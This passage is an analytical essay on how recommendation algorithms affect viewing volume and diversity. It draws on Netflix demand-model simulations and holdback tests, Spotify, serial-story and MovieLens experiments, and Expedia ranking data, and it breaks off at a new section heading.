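Recommending popular titles to everyone would raise the HHI as much as cutting the number of equally popular titles by 30%. The Gini coefficient would hardly change, presumably because most titles get little viewing under any recommender.

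Random recommendations barely make viewing more diverse because they have so little influence in the model that people mostly watch what they would have chosen without recommendations. This suggests that today's recommender leaves viewing almost as diverse as it would be if viewers followed their current tastes alone, although earlier recommendations helped form those tastes.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt claimed that the recommender was already spreading viewing widely in 2015. Their measure, effective catalogue size, is 1 if one title gets all the viewing and equals the number of titles if viewing is spread evenly. It was about four times as large with personalised rankings as with a popularity ranking. But in the simulation, matrix factorisation concentrates viewing almost as much as recommending popular titles does. The real system in 2015 combined several algorithms, so matrix factorisation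 alone may be an unfair benchmark for it. The fourfold difference also came from viewing records, not an experiment. Aridor, one of the model's developers, told Kellogg Insight that recommenders from ten years ago may have had a clustering problem that today's have largely overcome.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

The simulations compare whole recommenders. To see what recommendations do for individual titles, Zielnicki and colleagues compare how likely users were to play a title if Netflix recommended it to them with how likely an average user would have been to play it without a recommendation.

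Let T(1) and T(0) be the average chances of a play among the targeted users, with and without the recommendation. Let M(1) and M(0) be the same averages over all users. The difference between T(1) and M(0) has three parts:

- selection = T(0) − M(0)
- exposure = M(1) − M(0)
- targeting = [T(1) − T(0)] − [M(1) − M(0)]

Selection is how much more the targeted users would play the title than other users would, even without the recommendation. Exposure is the recommendation's average effect across all users (ATE). Targeting is its average effect on the targeted users (ATT) minus the ATE.

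In the example of fans and others from the first section, targeted users play the title 14.5% of the time with the recommendation and would play it 7.2% of the time without it. The average play rate without the recommendation is 2.8% across all users.

| Part | Fans-and-others example | Share in the example | Share at Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 7.2 − 2.8 = 4.4 points | 38% | 51.3% |
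| Exposure | 5.6 − 2.8 = 2.8 points | 24% | 6.8% |
| Targeting | 7.2 − 2.8 = 4.4 points | 38% | 41.9% |

The Netflix shares are averages that give more weight to titles the recommender shows more often. About half of the difference is selection, so recommendations didn't cause it. The other 48.7% is exposure and targeting, and targeting accounts for 86% of that.

These shares also show how selective the recommender is. If a recommendation triples an average user's chance of playing a typical recommended title, exposure adds twice her original chance. Exposure is 6.8% of the total difference, so the total difference is about 29 times her original chance. Targeted users with the recommendation are therefore about 30 times as likely to play the title as an average user without it. They would still be about 16 times as likely without the recommendation.

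On the same figures, the recommendation causes a little under half of the targeted users' plays of a title. This share is much larger than the 16% loss of engagement under random recommendations, because most of those users would otherwise have watched something else.

### How much of the targeting effect comes from the formula

Zielnicki and colleagues describe targeted users as more responsive to recommendations. In percentage points they are, but this largely follows from giving every user the same bonus. For a small probability p, the logit formula turns that bonus into a gain of about

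(exp β − 1) × p.

Averaging this gain over all users gives an exposure effect of about (exp β − 1) × M(0). The average gain among targeted users is about (exp β − 1) × T(0). Subtracting one from the other gives

targeting ≈ (exp β − 1) × selection.

In the fans-and-others example, a recommendation doubles everyone's chance of watching, so exp β − 1 is about 1 and the targeting effect equals the selection effect. In this model, a recommender that chose viewers only by their tastes, without any information about who responds to recommendations, would still have a large targeting effect.

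A model that gives fans and other users the same bonus could even produce a targeting effect when there is none. In the earlier case, fans have a bonus of 0.2 and other users have 1.1, so a recommendation adds about 1.9 points for both groups and the true targeting effect is zero. The model would estimate an ATT of 4.2 points and an ATE of 1.9, so its estimate of the targeting effect would be 2.3 points.

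The published shares do not follow the approximation exactly. If a recommendation triples the chance of a play, targeting should be about twice as large as selection, but at Netflix it is only 0.8 times as large. One possible reason is that some targeted users are already so likely to play a title that their chance can't triple. The bonuses in the published equation can also differ between titles, and they may be smaller for titles with the keenest audiences. The 41.9% therefore depends partly on the logit form and partly on the data, and checking it would require an experiment that withheld recommendations from targeted users.

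The comparison between recommenders is more informative, because the same formula applies to all of them. Selection, exposure and targeting are about equally important with matrix factorisation. Exposure accounts for nearly everything with random recommendations, since nobody is targeted. According to the model, today's recommender is therefore much better than the basic benchmark at finding the people who like a title most.

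### Which titles gain most from targeting

Zielnicki and colleagues find that moderately popular titles benefit most from recommendations. This differs from the 2006 "long tail" hypothesis that online services would help niche products in particular. A hypothetical example, in which a recommendation doubles every viewer's chance of playing a title, shows how moderately popular titles can benefit most.

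| Title | Average user's chance | Targeted users' chance | Exposure | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 5% | 7% | 5 points | 2 points |
| Moderately popular | 0.5% | 4% | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Niche | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.01 points | 0.29 points |

Hits appeal to so many people that the recommender gains little by choosing carefully whom to show them to. Niche titles have few keen viewers, and even those the recommender finds are not very likely to play the title on a given day. Moderately popular titles have sizeable audiences that differ clearly from the average user.

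In this example, however, the niche title gains the most relative to its usual audience. A service that wants more total viewing would care about percentage points, while the maker of a small film might care more about the proportional gain.

Targeting also helps children's titles more than others, and television series slightly more than films. Children's titles appeal strongly to some households and hardly at all to others, so careful targeting should help them. A hidden signal could also distort the estimate most easily for these titles because, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote, several members of a household often share one profile.

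### What two months of updates changed

The Netflix holdback test provides experimental evidence on total viewing and the mix of titles. Aridor and colleagues compared subscribers whose recommender was updated for 60 days with subscribers whose recommender stayed frozen.

| Outcome | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with a play | +0.21% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
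| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |
| Share of sessions' first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

The updates were routine. Netflix changed how it trained its ranking models, adjusted the weight of signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, added specialised models for parts of the app, and revised the data the models used. None of the changes was designed to favour titles of a particular level of popularity.

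Even so, viewing moved away from the biggest hits. Aridor and colleagues divided titles into the top 5% by plays, the next 45% and the bottom half. The top group lost some of its share of both recommendations and plays, mostly to the middle group, while the bottom half's share hardly changed. The result was the same when they ranked titles using only plays by viewers with the frozen recommender, which the updates could not have affected directly.

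Their explanation is that a recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to predict who would like something else. A better algorithm can learn more from the same data. This makes little difference to hits, which already reach their audiences, or to niche titles, which still have too few plays to learn from. Titles in the middle group have enough data and enough potential viewers to benefit. This explanation is plausible, but their formal model assumes that better technology helps the middle group most. The experiment is consistent with that assumption but doesn't show why it holds.

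The HHI fell by 5.7% for recommendations but only 1.2% for plays, possibly because viewers can still search for the hits or continue a series.

If gains added up over the years, ten years of updates at the test's pace would add far more engagement than the 4% in the simulation. The test's 0.21% gain may understate that pace, because it is an average over 60 days during which updates were still being made. But gains may not add up, because some updates probably replace earlier ones and others may only keep the recommender suited to a changing catalogue.

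The simulation and test results agree more closely on how viewing spreads out as recommendations improve. In the simulation, moving from matrix factorisation to today's recommender increases engagement by 4.2% and reduces the HHI by 27%, or 6.5% for each 1% increase in engagement. In the test, the HHI for plays fell by 5.7% for each 1% increase in days with a play. The two figures may be close partly by luck, since they cover changes of very different sizes. Still, the test supports the simulation's finding that better recommendations at Netflix add viewing and spread it over more titles.

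### Podcasts and serials

Experiments elsewhere have directly compared personalised recommendations with ones based on popularity, a comparison Netflix has only simulated. The best documented took place at Spotify in spring 2019. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* that it covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app. For about half, an algorithm chose the podcasts based mainly on the music they listened to. The others saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

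Over two weeks, personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 29% and the number of people who tried any podcast by 36%. The increase in streams came entirely from people who would not otherwise have listened. Those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts.

The 29% increase isn't directly comparable with the Netflix figures. These users were new to podcasts, so they started from a low level, and some of the extra listening may have replaced music. But podcast streams rose by 56% from the home screen and by 10% elsewhere in the app, so personalisation didn't just move plays from one part of the app to another.

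The effects shrank quickly once the test ended, which suggests that the recommendations mostly worked while people could see them. The later weeks are a weak test of lasting effects, though, because Spotify removed the row for a few weeks and then gave everyone the personalised version in late May, so both groups received the same treatment from then on.

*When Personalization Expands Markets* (Sohn, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform for serialised stories. It compared personalised and popularity-based recommendations among 400,000 users and 714 titles over 91 days. Personalisation increased total engagement, paid consumption and the number of users starting new titles, and it made viewing less concentrated.

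Sohn and colleagues argue that serials leave more room for growth because episodes are short and people can start another series while they wait for the next instalment. The Netflix demand model can't represent this well because it allows only one title a day. Lee and Lee, who ran a field experiment with digital comics, point out that recommendations could also have a drawback for serials, since personalisation may make it easier to abandon one series for another.

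The following table puts all the comparisons in the same direction, from the less personalised or older recommender to the better one.

| Comparison | Total use | Concentration across titles |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix simulation, from popular titles | Engagement +14% | HHI −30% |
| Netflix simulation, from matrix factorisation | Engagement +4% | HHI −27% |
| Netflix holdback test | Days with a play +0.21% | HHI −1.2% |
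| Spotify podcasts, from popular titles | Podcast streams +29% | Gini −7% |
| Serials, from popular titles | Up | Down |

Each of the two effects has the same direction in all five studies, but the sizes vary too much to give a general figure for how much personalisation adds. The Spotify percentage covers only the 1,000 most popular podcasts.

The results are more mixed on the variety that each person consumes. Netflix subscribers played 1.2% more titles after the updates. At Spotify, an index of how widely a listener's podcasts ranged across categories was about 11% lower with personalised recommendations, even though listeners' choices differed more from one another. These findings are compatible because a person can play more titles while choosing from the same categories or fewer.

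Holtz and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which a recommender left the variety of each person's choices unchanged or slightly higher but concentrated sales on fewer products overall. The two experiments used different algorithms and measures of diversity, so a recommender that spreads out viewing on one service may not spread out sales in a shop.

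## How much viewing does a title bring on its own?

A title's incremental viewing is the viewing that would disappear if the service dropped it. Zielnicki and colleagues define it as engagement with the title in the catalogue minus engagement without it, added up over users:

incremental viewing of j = Σ [E(i, all titles) − E(i, all titles except j)],

where E is user i's engagement on a given day.

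Public figures measure a title's total viewing rather than the viewing it adds. According to No Film School's *97 Billion Hours*, Netflix members spent 454.3 million hours on the thriller series *His & Hers* in the first half of 2026 and 266.8 million on the film *War Machine*. *War Machine* had more views, 146.9 million against 104 million, because it is much shorter. Neither measure shows how many of these people would otherwise have watched something else on Netflix.

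Suppose that on a given day 10% of users play title A, 50% play other titles and 40% watch nothing. If the service removes A, the plain logit divides A's viewers among the remaining options in proportion to those options' shares. The share watching nothing rises to 40/90, or 44.4%, so engagement falls from 60% to 55.6%. A accounts for 10 points of plays but only 4.4 points of incremental viewing, because the other 5.6 points move to other titles.

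If s(A) is the title's share of choices and s(0) is the share of the outside option, the calculation is

incremental viewing = s(A) × s(0) / [1 − s(A)].

The last part, s(0) / [1 − s(A)], is the diversion ratio from A to the outside option. It is close to 40% for every small title on this service, so the plain logit would rank titles by incremental viewing in the same order as by plays.

Differences in taste can change the order. Here are two services where A, the other titles and the outside option have the same overall shares as before.

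| Users | A | Other titles | Nothing | Nothing, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, half who like A | 20% | 70% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Service 1, other half | 0% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Service 1, all | 10% | 50% | 40% | 41.25% |
| Service 2, half who like A | 20% | 10% | 70% | 87.5% |
| Service 2, other half | 0% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Service 2, all | 10% | 50% | 40% | 48.75% |

On the first service, A appeals to people who watch something almost every day and have plenty of alternatives, so removing it lowers engagement by only 1.25 points. On the second, it appeals to people who otherwise watch very little, and removing it lowers engagement by 8.75 points. Mortimer's formula for such mixtures weights each group's diversion ratio by its share of A's plays. On each service, all of A's plays come from one group, so the diversion ratio to the outside option is 12.5% on the first and 87.5%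 on the second.

The Netflix model gets its groups from viewing histories, so it can in principle distinguish these two cases. But the result depends heavily on diversion to the outside option, which Conlon and Mortimer found can vary a lot with small changes in a model's specification. The salience experiment provides only eight measurements of this diversion, each for a large, randomly selected group of titles. These can show whether the model's average is about right, but not whether it correctly predicts which of two titles would send more viewers away.

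Incremental values also don't add up to the value of the catalogue. If 10% of users choose each of six titles and 40% watch nothing, the plain logit predicts that removing any one title would lower the share of users who watch something by 4.4 percentage points. The six values sum to about 27 points, but removing all six titles would lower the share by all 60 points. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore write their formula for sets of titles, which would let a service value a studio's package as a whole.

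### What takes the empty slot

The examples so far assume that removing A doesn't change how attractive the other titles are. On a real homepage, removing A frees its slots, and the titles that fill them get a recommendation bonus.

Suppose the service in the first example was recommending A to everyone and, once A is removed, recommends title B instead, which 5% of users were already playing without a recommendation. With a bonus of 0.81, the share watching nothing rises only to 41.6%, and A's incremental viewing drops from 4.4 points to 1.6. If only 0.5% of users had been playing B, A's incremental viewing would be 4.1 points. Estimating A's incremental viewing therefore requires a good guess about what the recommender would show instead.

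Zielnicki and colleagues fill each free slot by drawing at random from the titles that are not already among the user's recommendations. The chance of drawing title j is

Pr(recommend j) = exp u(j) / Σ exp u(k),

where u is the utility that the demand model predicts for this user, and the sum runs over all the titles she isn't already seeing. The more accurate substitute for the recommender that the team used for the salience experiment would probably handle new titles badly, because it had learned from recommendations under the existing catalogue.

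The random draw may make titles look more valuable than they are, because it can pick weaker replacements than a real recommender would, which increases the estimated loss. If the best available replacement accounts for 2% of the sum, the draw picks it only 2% of the time, whereas a real recommender would presumably pick something near the top of the list.

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from another Netflix team, uses logged exploration rather than guesses to estimate how much an item adds compared with the recommender's next-best alternative. Take the users for whom A is the recommender's first choice and B its second. Exploration sometimes shows them B instead, and those sessions show what would happen without A. If 12% of these users press play when they see A and 10% when they see B, A adds 2 percentage points for them. It adds nothing for users with a different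 first choice. The team weights each session by the inverse of its logged probability, as in the earlier calculation of the average effect.

This takes a lot of resources when a recommender works in several stages, with one model selecting candidates and others ranking them. Guo and colleagues then calculate a title's overall value by multiplying two simpler quantities. "Irreplaceability" is the gain from showing the title in sessions where it is a candidate, and "universality" is the share of sessions where it is one. A niche title that adds 2 points in 5% of sessions has the same overall value, 0.1 points, as a broad one that adds 0.125 points in 80% of sessions.

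Netflix has tested this method against real removals in 11 A/B tests, taking series of rows off the homepage and measuring the loss in engagement. The method's estimates had an R² of 0.82 with the measured losses, which is encouraging, since there is no published test of this kind for the demand model's title values.

The tests removed rows from the recommender but left the titles in the catalogue, so members could still search for them. A series that its fans always look up by name might add almost nothing by this measure, yet the service could lose a lot of viewing if the licence expired. Netflix built the method for the people who design rows, and it suits them better than it suits the people who buy films.

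### Titles that nobody has played yet

For a title that Netflix doesn't have, the calculation is instead engagement with the title added minus engagement with the current catalogue. The main demand model can't do this because it estimates a title's traits from the people who play it, and nobody on Netflix has played this one.

Zielnicki and colleagues built a second version of the demand model that uses only information available before release. Netflix describes each title with 256 numbers, based mainly on tags people assigned to it, along with facts such as cast and genre. A small neural network inside the model condenses these numbers into the shorter list of traits the model uses. The rest of the model stays the same.

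This version closely fits the viewing shares of existing titles (an R² of 0.96), but that is a weak test. With 256 numbers to work from, the network might simply learn to identify individual titles and assign each one the traits that viewers' choices imply, which would make it useless for titles it was not trained on.

To check for this, the team split the titles at random into two groups. During training, the model calculated the first group's traits from the tags and learned the second group's from choices, as in the main version. The team then replaced the second group's traits with ones calculated from the tags. For these held-out titles, the R² was 0.64.

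An R² of 0.64 is decent for film demand, but it leaves a lot of room for error on a single purchase. It implies a typical error of at least 60% of the standard deviation in shares, and a few hits make that standard deviation large. If the standard deviation were three times the average title's share, the typical error would be at least 1.8 times that average share.

Prediction is probably harder still for a real launch. The held-out titles were already on Netflix, and the team appears to have used the recommendations viewers actually received, as it did for the main model. Those recommendations reflect what Netflix had already learned about who likes each title. For a new title, a forecaster has to estimate the recommendations as well as the traits.

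Another difficulty is that Zielnicki and colleagues suggest using such estimates to schedule releases, but their utility formula has no term for how recently a title arrived. Recency seems to matter a good deal, since Netflix reports that five of its ten most-watched shows in the first half of 2026 premiered during those six months.

The main version predicts the salience experiment's diversion ratios better than the tag-based one (an R² of 0.73 against 0.65), but only with a lot of data. Zielnicki and colleagues re-estimated both versions on samples ranging from 0.5% to 100% of their two million users. The tag-based version predicted better on samples smaller than about 30% (roughly 600,000 users), and it lost much less accuracy as the sample shrank.

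The likely reason is the number of plays per title. At the earlier rate of about 2,000 plays per million users over five weeks, the average title gets 4,000 plays in the full sample but only 40 with 1% of the users, and most titles get far fewer than the average. Tags help because the model can apply what it learns from one baking show to all the others. With enough plays, though, the model can learn similarities from viewers' choices that aren't in the descriptions. Mortimer makes the same point about snacks, where estimates based on a list of characteristics can be wrong about how close a substitute Peanut M&M's or a Milky Way is for a Snickers.

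A smaller service might therefore do better with tags, unless it can collect data for much longer than 35 days. With either version, a buyer would also want to know which titles will benefit from better targeting, which Aridor and colleagues warn may be hard to predict.

### What the title values leave out

Zielnicki and colleagues don't publish the incremental viewing of any title, because Netflix keeps those numbers confidential. So outsiders can't see how much a ranking by incremental viewing differs from a ranking by plays, or whether the estimates for particular titles look plausible.

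A leaked internal document gives some idea of how Netflix valued titles in 2021. Netflix credited the first season of *Squid Game* with $891.1 million of "impact value" against a cost of $21.4 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The National (2021). The calculation started from an "adjusted view share" that gave extra weight to new customers and to people who rarely used Netflix, since the show might be a reason they had not cancelled. *Squid Game* scored 353 on a measure where 9 or 10 was high. The document did not include the formulas, so it's unclear whether Netflix subtracted the viewing that other titles would have had instead.

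The demand model gives no such extra weight. It covers only existing subscribers and counts a day with a play equally for everyone, so it doesn't capture people's decisions to join for a particular show or cancel without it. In the first example, suppose 1% of the 10,000 users would also cancel if A disappeared. The platform would lose only about 56 more plays a day, on top of the 444 already lost, but it would also lose 100 monthly fees.

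Amazon has tried to measure directly the sign-ups each show brings. Its "cost per first stream" divides what a show cost to make and market by the number of people who streamed it first after joining Prime (Fortune, 2018). *The Grand Tour* cost $78 million, or $49 per first stream, while *Good Girls Revolt* cost more than $1,500 per first stream and did not get a second season. But the measure also counts people who joined Prime for the free delivery, and a popular show will get credit for many of them.

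Treating all titles as rivals also works badly for a series with several seasons. In the logit, removing the fourth season of *Bridgerton* would make the earlier ones slightly more popular, but their viewing nearly tripled when it came out. According to Netflix, the whole franchise had 180 million views in that half-year, including 100 million for the new season. The older seasons must therefore have gained roughly 50 million views, some of them probably at the expense of other titles.

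Finally, in the model, one person's viewing never affects what another person wants to watch. *KPop Demon Hunters* had only a small cinema release in June 2025, but talk about it grew so much while it was on Netflix that a wider release in August topped the American box office. It still had 130 million views on Netflix in the first half of 2026. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that a mid-sized title very rarely reaches enough of the right people for their online conversations to keep growing, and that this is very hard to predict.

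## Does a recommendation inform viewers or only draw attention?

The recommendation bonus measures how much a recommendation adds to a title's appeal, but it doesn't show why. The recommendation may draw a viewer's attention to a title she might never have thought of among the 7,000 available. It would then add the title to what economists call her consideration set, the few options she weighs up. Or the recommendation may give her information about a title she had already noticed and passed over. If she liked earlier recommendations, she may now expect to like this title more than she did before.

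Her chance of playing the title is

Pr(play) = Pr(consider) × Pr(play if considered).

Suppose a recommendation doubles this chance from 1% to 2%. Either explanation could account for it.

| | Considers it | Plays it if she considers it | Plays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation, attention story | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Recommendation, attention story | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| No recommendation, information story | 100% | 1% | 1% |
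| Recommendation, information story | 100% | 2% | 2% |

Viewing data contain only the last column. Randomly withholding recommendations separates the bonus from taste, but it doesn't separate attention from information, because a recommendation changes both at once. Separating those two requires an experiment that changes one without the other.

### The MovieLens experiment

MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website where people rate films and get personal recommendations. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues describe an experiment they ran there between March and October 2021. They used a survey to make people think about a film without recommending it.

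For each user, the team ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split them, in order, into sets of three. From each set, they randomly assigned one film to a control group, one to a survey-only group and one to a group that the site could recommend. Each group therefore had 250 films, and the user was about equally likely to enjoy the films in each group.

When a user visited the site, she first answered questions about ten films from the survey-only and recommendation groups, seeing only each film's title and poster. For each film she hadn't seen, she gave the rating she expected to give it and said how sure she was. She then went to the homepage, where eight "top picks" from the recommendation group appeared with their predicted ratings.

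The main analysis covers 1,006 users. MovieLens doesn't stream films, so the team relied on what users reported. One measure counts every film that a user rated during the study. A stricter one requires that the user had previously marked the film as unseen or gave a viewing date within the study. The next table covers only sets of three in which the user came across at least one film through the experiment.

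| Group | Watched, stricter measure | Watched, ratings measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the stricter measure, the survey added 0.2 percentage points and the recommendation another 1.8. (The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as the gain over the control group, but in the regression they are in addition to the 0.2.) Attention would then explain only a tenth of the total effect on this measure, but almost half on the ratings measure.

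The stricter measure is probably more accurate. Users had to immediately rate any film in the survey that they had already seen, so the ratings measure can count a film they watched years ago as new viewing.

But 0.2 points probably understates the survey's effect. The comparison includes about 31,000 survey-only films, counting a film once for each user who had it in that group, and users gave an expected rating for only about 14,000 of them. If the survey had no effect on the others, it added roughly 0.4 points for those 14,000.

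Another comparison in the paper uses only films that appeared in the survey, some of which the site then recommended. The recommendation added 1.2 points on both measures, with the stricter one rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. Adding the 0.4 points gives a total of 1.6, of which attention would account for about a quarter. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples, but it still leaves most of the effect to something other than the kind of attention the survey draws.

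### Did the survey make people consider the films?

The experiment separates information from attention only if the survey draws as much attention to a film as the homepage does. The survey may draw more, because users had to answer a question about every film but could scroll past the top picks. However, the homepage appeared just when users were looking for something to watch, and could show the same film on several visits. Unlike the survey, it also let them click through to a trailer and synopsis.

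The site's logs give some reason for doubt. A recommendation raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 points, from a baseline of 1.2%, while the survey had no measurable effect. Aridor and colleagues treat these visits as a sign that recommendations lead people to gather information, but people also open the page when they are seriously considering a film. If the survey prompted no extra visits, it may not have prompted much consideration either, and some of the 1.2 points would then reflect attention rather than information.

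Other researchers do count this sort of behaviour as consideration. *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?* reports a randomised experiment at an online bookshop, where personalised recommendations made customers 12.4% more likely to buy. It attributes the gain largely to customers considering more books and engaging more closely with each one. The two experiments' conclusions differ partly because the researchers distinguish attention from information differently.

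A cleaner design would show films in the same homepage slots with and without the predicted rating, and tell users that the site had picked some of the films at random. Attention would then be nearly equal and only the information would differ.

### What users expected of the films

The survey answers allow a more direct check, since information should change what people expect. Users were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it on a five-star scale. They were about three percentage points less likely to watch a film if they were completely unsure how they would rate it than if they were completely sure.

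On average, though, recommending a film had no clear effect on how sure users were or on how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. For users who were least certain to begin with, recommendations reduced uncertainty by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought expected ratings only about 0.06 stars closer to the site's prediction. Based on the links between expectations and viewing, changes of that size would add only about 0.1 points of viewing, compared with the 1.2 points that recommendations added.

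Aridor and colleagues have a good reply to this. They could measure changes in expectations only for films that users still hadn't watched, so anyone a recommendation persuaded to watch a film would have dropped out of the comparison. Users watched about 12 extra films for every 1,000 that the site recommended, so a recommendation could have completely changed a few people's minds and left the average among everyone else almost unchanged.

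Another result is harder to fit with the idea that recommendations inform viewers. The stricter measure implies that recommending a film a user expects to give three stars adds about 2.6 points if she is completely sure of her rating, but only 0.2 if she is completely unsure. If recommendations worked mainly by resolving doubt, one might expect the opposite. It looks more as if they remind people of films they already had an opinion on. This evidence isn't decisive, because people rarely watch films they are unsure about, so a recommendation that multiplied the odds of watching any film by the same factor would also add few points for those films.

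A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), again concludes that information matters more than consideration. Its abstract gives no new percentages, but adds that the information effect is particularly strong among less experienced users. This makes sense, since people who have seen fewer films know less about which ones they would like. Even the less experienced users had rated more than 100 films, which was a requirement for joining the experiment.

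The team invited 4,572 active users, and 1,452 enrolled. Aridor and Goncalves (2024), who published the survey data for other researchers, warn that the respondents were not a random sample of users and that their answers cover a limited part of the catalogue.

Information may also matter more on MovieLens than on a streaming service. People go to MovieLens for advice, and the site earns nothing from steering them towards a film. They then have to find the film somewhere else, perhaps days later, when merely having seen the poster may have little effect. On Netflix, a viewer who notices a title can play it at once, so attention alone could have a much larger effect.

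### Films that viewers already know

*Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016) reports an older experiment, run with a telecoms company that rented out films through its customers' televisions. In July 2012, the company added a menu of the most popular films of the past weeks. Over 24 weeks, it randomly swapped films out of their true order and changed the number of "likes" displayed for each to match its new position. About 22,000 users rented from the menu, paying between $1.30 and $5.20 a film.

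Moving a film up one place increased its weekly sales by 4% on average. But a promoted film sold 15.9% less than a film that belonged in that place, and a demoted film sold 27.7% more than one that belonged in the lower place. Customers clearly used more than the menu to decide. Their own likes then moved the films back towards their original ranks fairly quickly.

The swaps had much less influence on famous films. Each place moved had an 84% smaller effect on the quarter of films with the most votes on the film site IMDb than on the rest. Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggest that customers already knew how good these films were, so they learned little from a false popularity ranking. This fits the idea that recommendations inform viewers, but we would expect much the same result if recommendations only drew attention, because people already know that famous films exist.

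Comparing the company's two types of subscriber might have helped to separate the explanations. Premium subscribers could see the number of likes, while standard subscribers saw only the order of the films. A stronger reaction to the same swap among premium subscribers would have meant that the likes themselves probably mattered. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the two groups may have different tastes and anyone can guess that the first film on a "most popular" menu is popular.

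### Curiosity

Viewers also press play out of curiosity, which neither explanation covers. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) starts from a psychological theory that people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge. To notice the gap, they must already know something about the subject.

Their measure of curiosity has three ingredients:

- how far a title is from what the viewer knows
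- how much she has watched that is similar to the title
- how large a gap she has recently been used to

As a title gets further from a viewer's usual taste, her curiosity about it first rises and then falls. The distance at which it peaks depends on the other two ingredients. Suppose two documentaries are equally far from her usual taste, but she has seen several films related to the first and none related to the second. The first should make her more curious, because she knows enough to wonder about it.

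Li and Tuzhilin added this measure to the recommender of a large Asian video-streaming platform and compared it with the existing system in a randomised experiment. Clicks, video views and time spent increased significantly, and the platform has kept the new version. The gains were larger for people with longer viewing histories and more recent activity.

The experiment shows that the new recommender worked better, but it can't show that curiosity was the reason. The measure changed which titles people saw, and a more varied page might have increased viewing even if nobody felt curious. A separate survey supports the measure, which matched people's reported curiosity better than the alternatives did. The larger gains for people with long histories also fit the theory, but the measure may simply be more accurate when it has more data.

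These results can be reconciled with those from MovieLens, where users tended to avoid films they were unsure about. Being unsure whether a film is any good is different from wondering what happens in it. A trailer can reduce viewers' doubts about a film's quality while making them more curious about its plot.

### What this means for the Netflix model

The Netflix demand model adds a recommendation bonus to a title's utility, so it doesn't need to distinguish attention from information. For most titles, the two would look nearly the same in the model. If a viewer considers a title a third of the time and a recommendation makes her consider it every time, her chance of playing it triples, as it would with a bonus of about 1.1.

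Drawing attention and adding utility have different effects on titles that viewers already have in mind. If a viewer considers a hit 80% of the time without a recommendation, extra attention can raise her chance of playing it by at most a quarter, because she can't consider it more than 100% of the time. The utility bonus would still roughly triple her odds of playing it. A model based only on attention would therefore predict much smaller gains for well-known titles than a model that includes the bonus.

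Zielnicki and colleagues tested a version of the Netflix model in which recommendations affect only which titles a viewer considers, and it did worse in validation. This is evidence that recommendations do more than draw attention, and it agrees with the MovieLens results. But it is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the version may have done worse for another reason, such as a poor model of how viewers find titles that weren't recommended to them.

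Evidence from MovieLens also gives some support for applying the bonus only to the recommended title. Users were more certain what to expect from films similar to ones they had watched, but recommending a film had no measurable effect on their certainty about similar films. The Netflix model likewise changes a viewer's predicted taste for related titles when she watches something, but not when she only sees it on the homepage.

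Whether recommendations inform viewers or only draw attention matters most when the model simulates a worse recommender. A badly chosen title in a prominent slot gets as large a bonus as a well-chosen one if the bonus comes purely from attention, but if it comes from information, the bonus should shrink as viewers learn that the picks are poor. The Netflix simulations keep the bonus fixed, so they would not include this decline. Netflix could test for the decline by giving some users worse recommendations for a few months and checking whether the effect of each recommendation fades.

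## What do experiments in online shops add?

Online shops usually record more of each decision than streaming services do. A shopper looks at a list, clicks on a few products to learn more and perhaps buys one, so the log records searching separately from choosing. On Netflix, a viewer often does both by pressing play. Products also have prices, which let an analyst convert utility into dollars.

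A shop also earns more from some products than from others. Suppose 3% of customers would buy chair A if it came first in the list, and the shop makes $5 on each sale. Only 2% would buy chair B if it came first, but the shop makes $15 on each sale. For every 1,000 customers, putting A first brings 30 sales and $150, while putting B first brings 20 sales and $300. A flat-fee streaming service doesn't earn a margin each time someone plays a title, although it may have other reasons to favour one, such as owning it.

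### Random order at Expedia

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) covers 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. About a third of the searches returned hotels in random order, and the rest used Expedia's own ranking.

When the hotels were listed in random order, those at the top were no better than the others. Yet hotels in the first five positions were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than similar hotels in position 21 or below. For positions 6 to 10, the advantage was 2.7 points. These differences are large, because the average hotel got a click only 4.4% of the time.

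Position made almost no difference to whether a click led to a booking. About 6.7% of clicks did, and the rate for the first five positions was within 0.01 percentage points of the rate for the lowest ones. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about −0.5 to +0.6 percentage points. A high position therefore brought a hotel more bookings only because more people clicked on it.

With Expedia's own ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. The results from the random order suggest that this happened because Expedia was putting the hotels people wanted at the top. Without those results, an analyst might conclude that a high position persuades people to book a hotel they have already read about.

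Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it oversampled those that ended in a booking. The 6.7% is therefore not the site's true booking rate, and Ursu avoids comparing the size of the effects under the two rankings, though comparing positions within the random order is safer.

Even there, people chose which hotels to click on, although the hotels they saw were random. Somebody who clicks on the thirtieth hotel may have found nothing she liked among the first 29, or may have noticed something especially appealing about this one. Either would make her more likely to book it. If a high position also made people slightly keener to book, the two effects could cancel out, leaving the booking rate after a click the same at every position.

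### Treating position as a search cost

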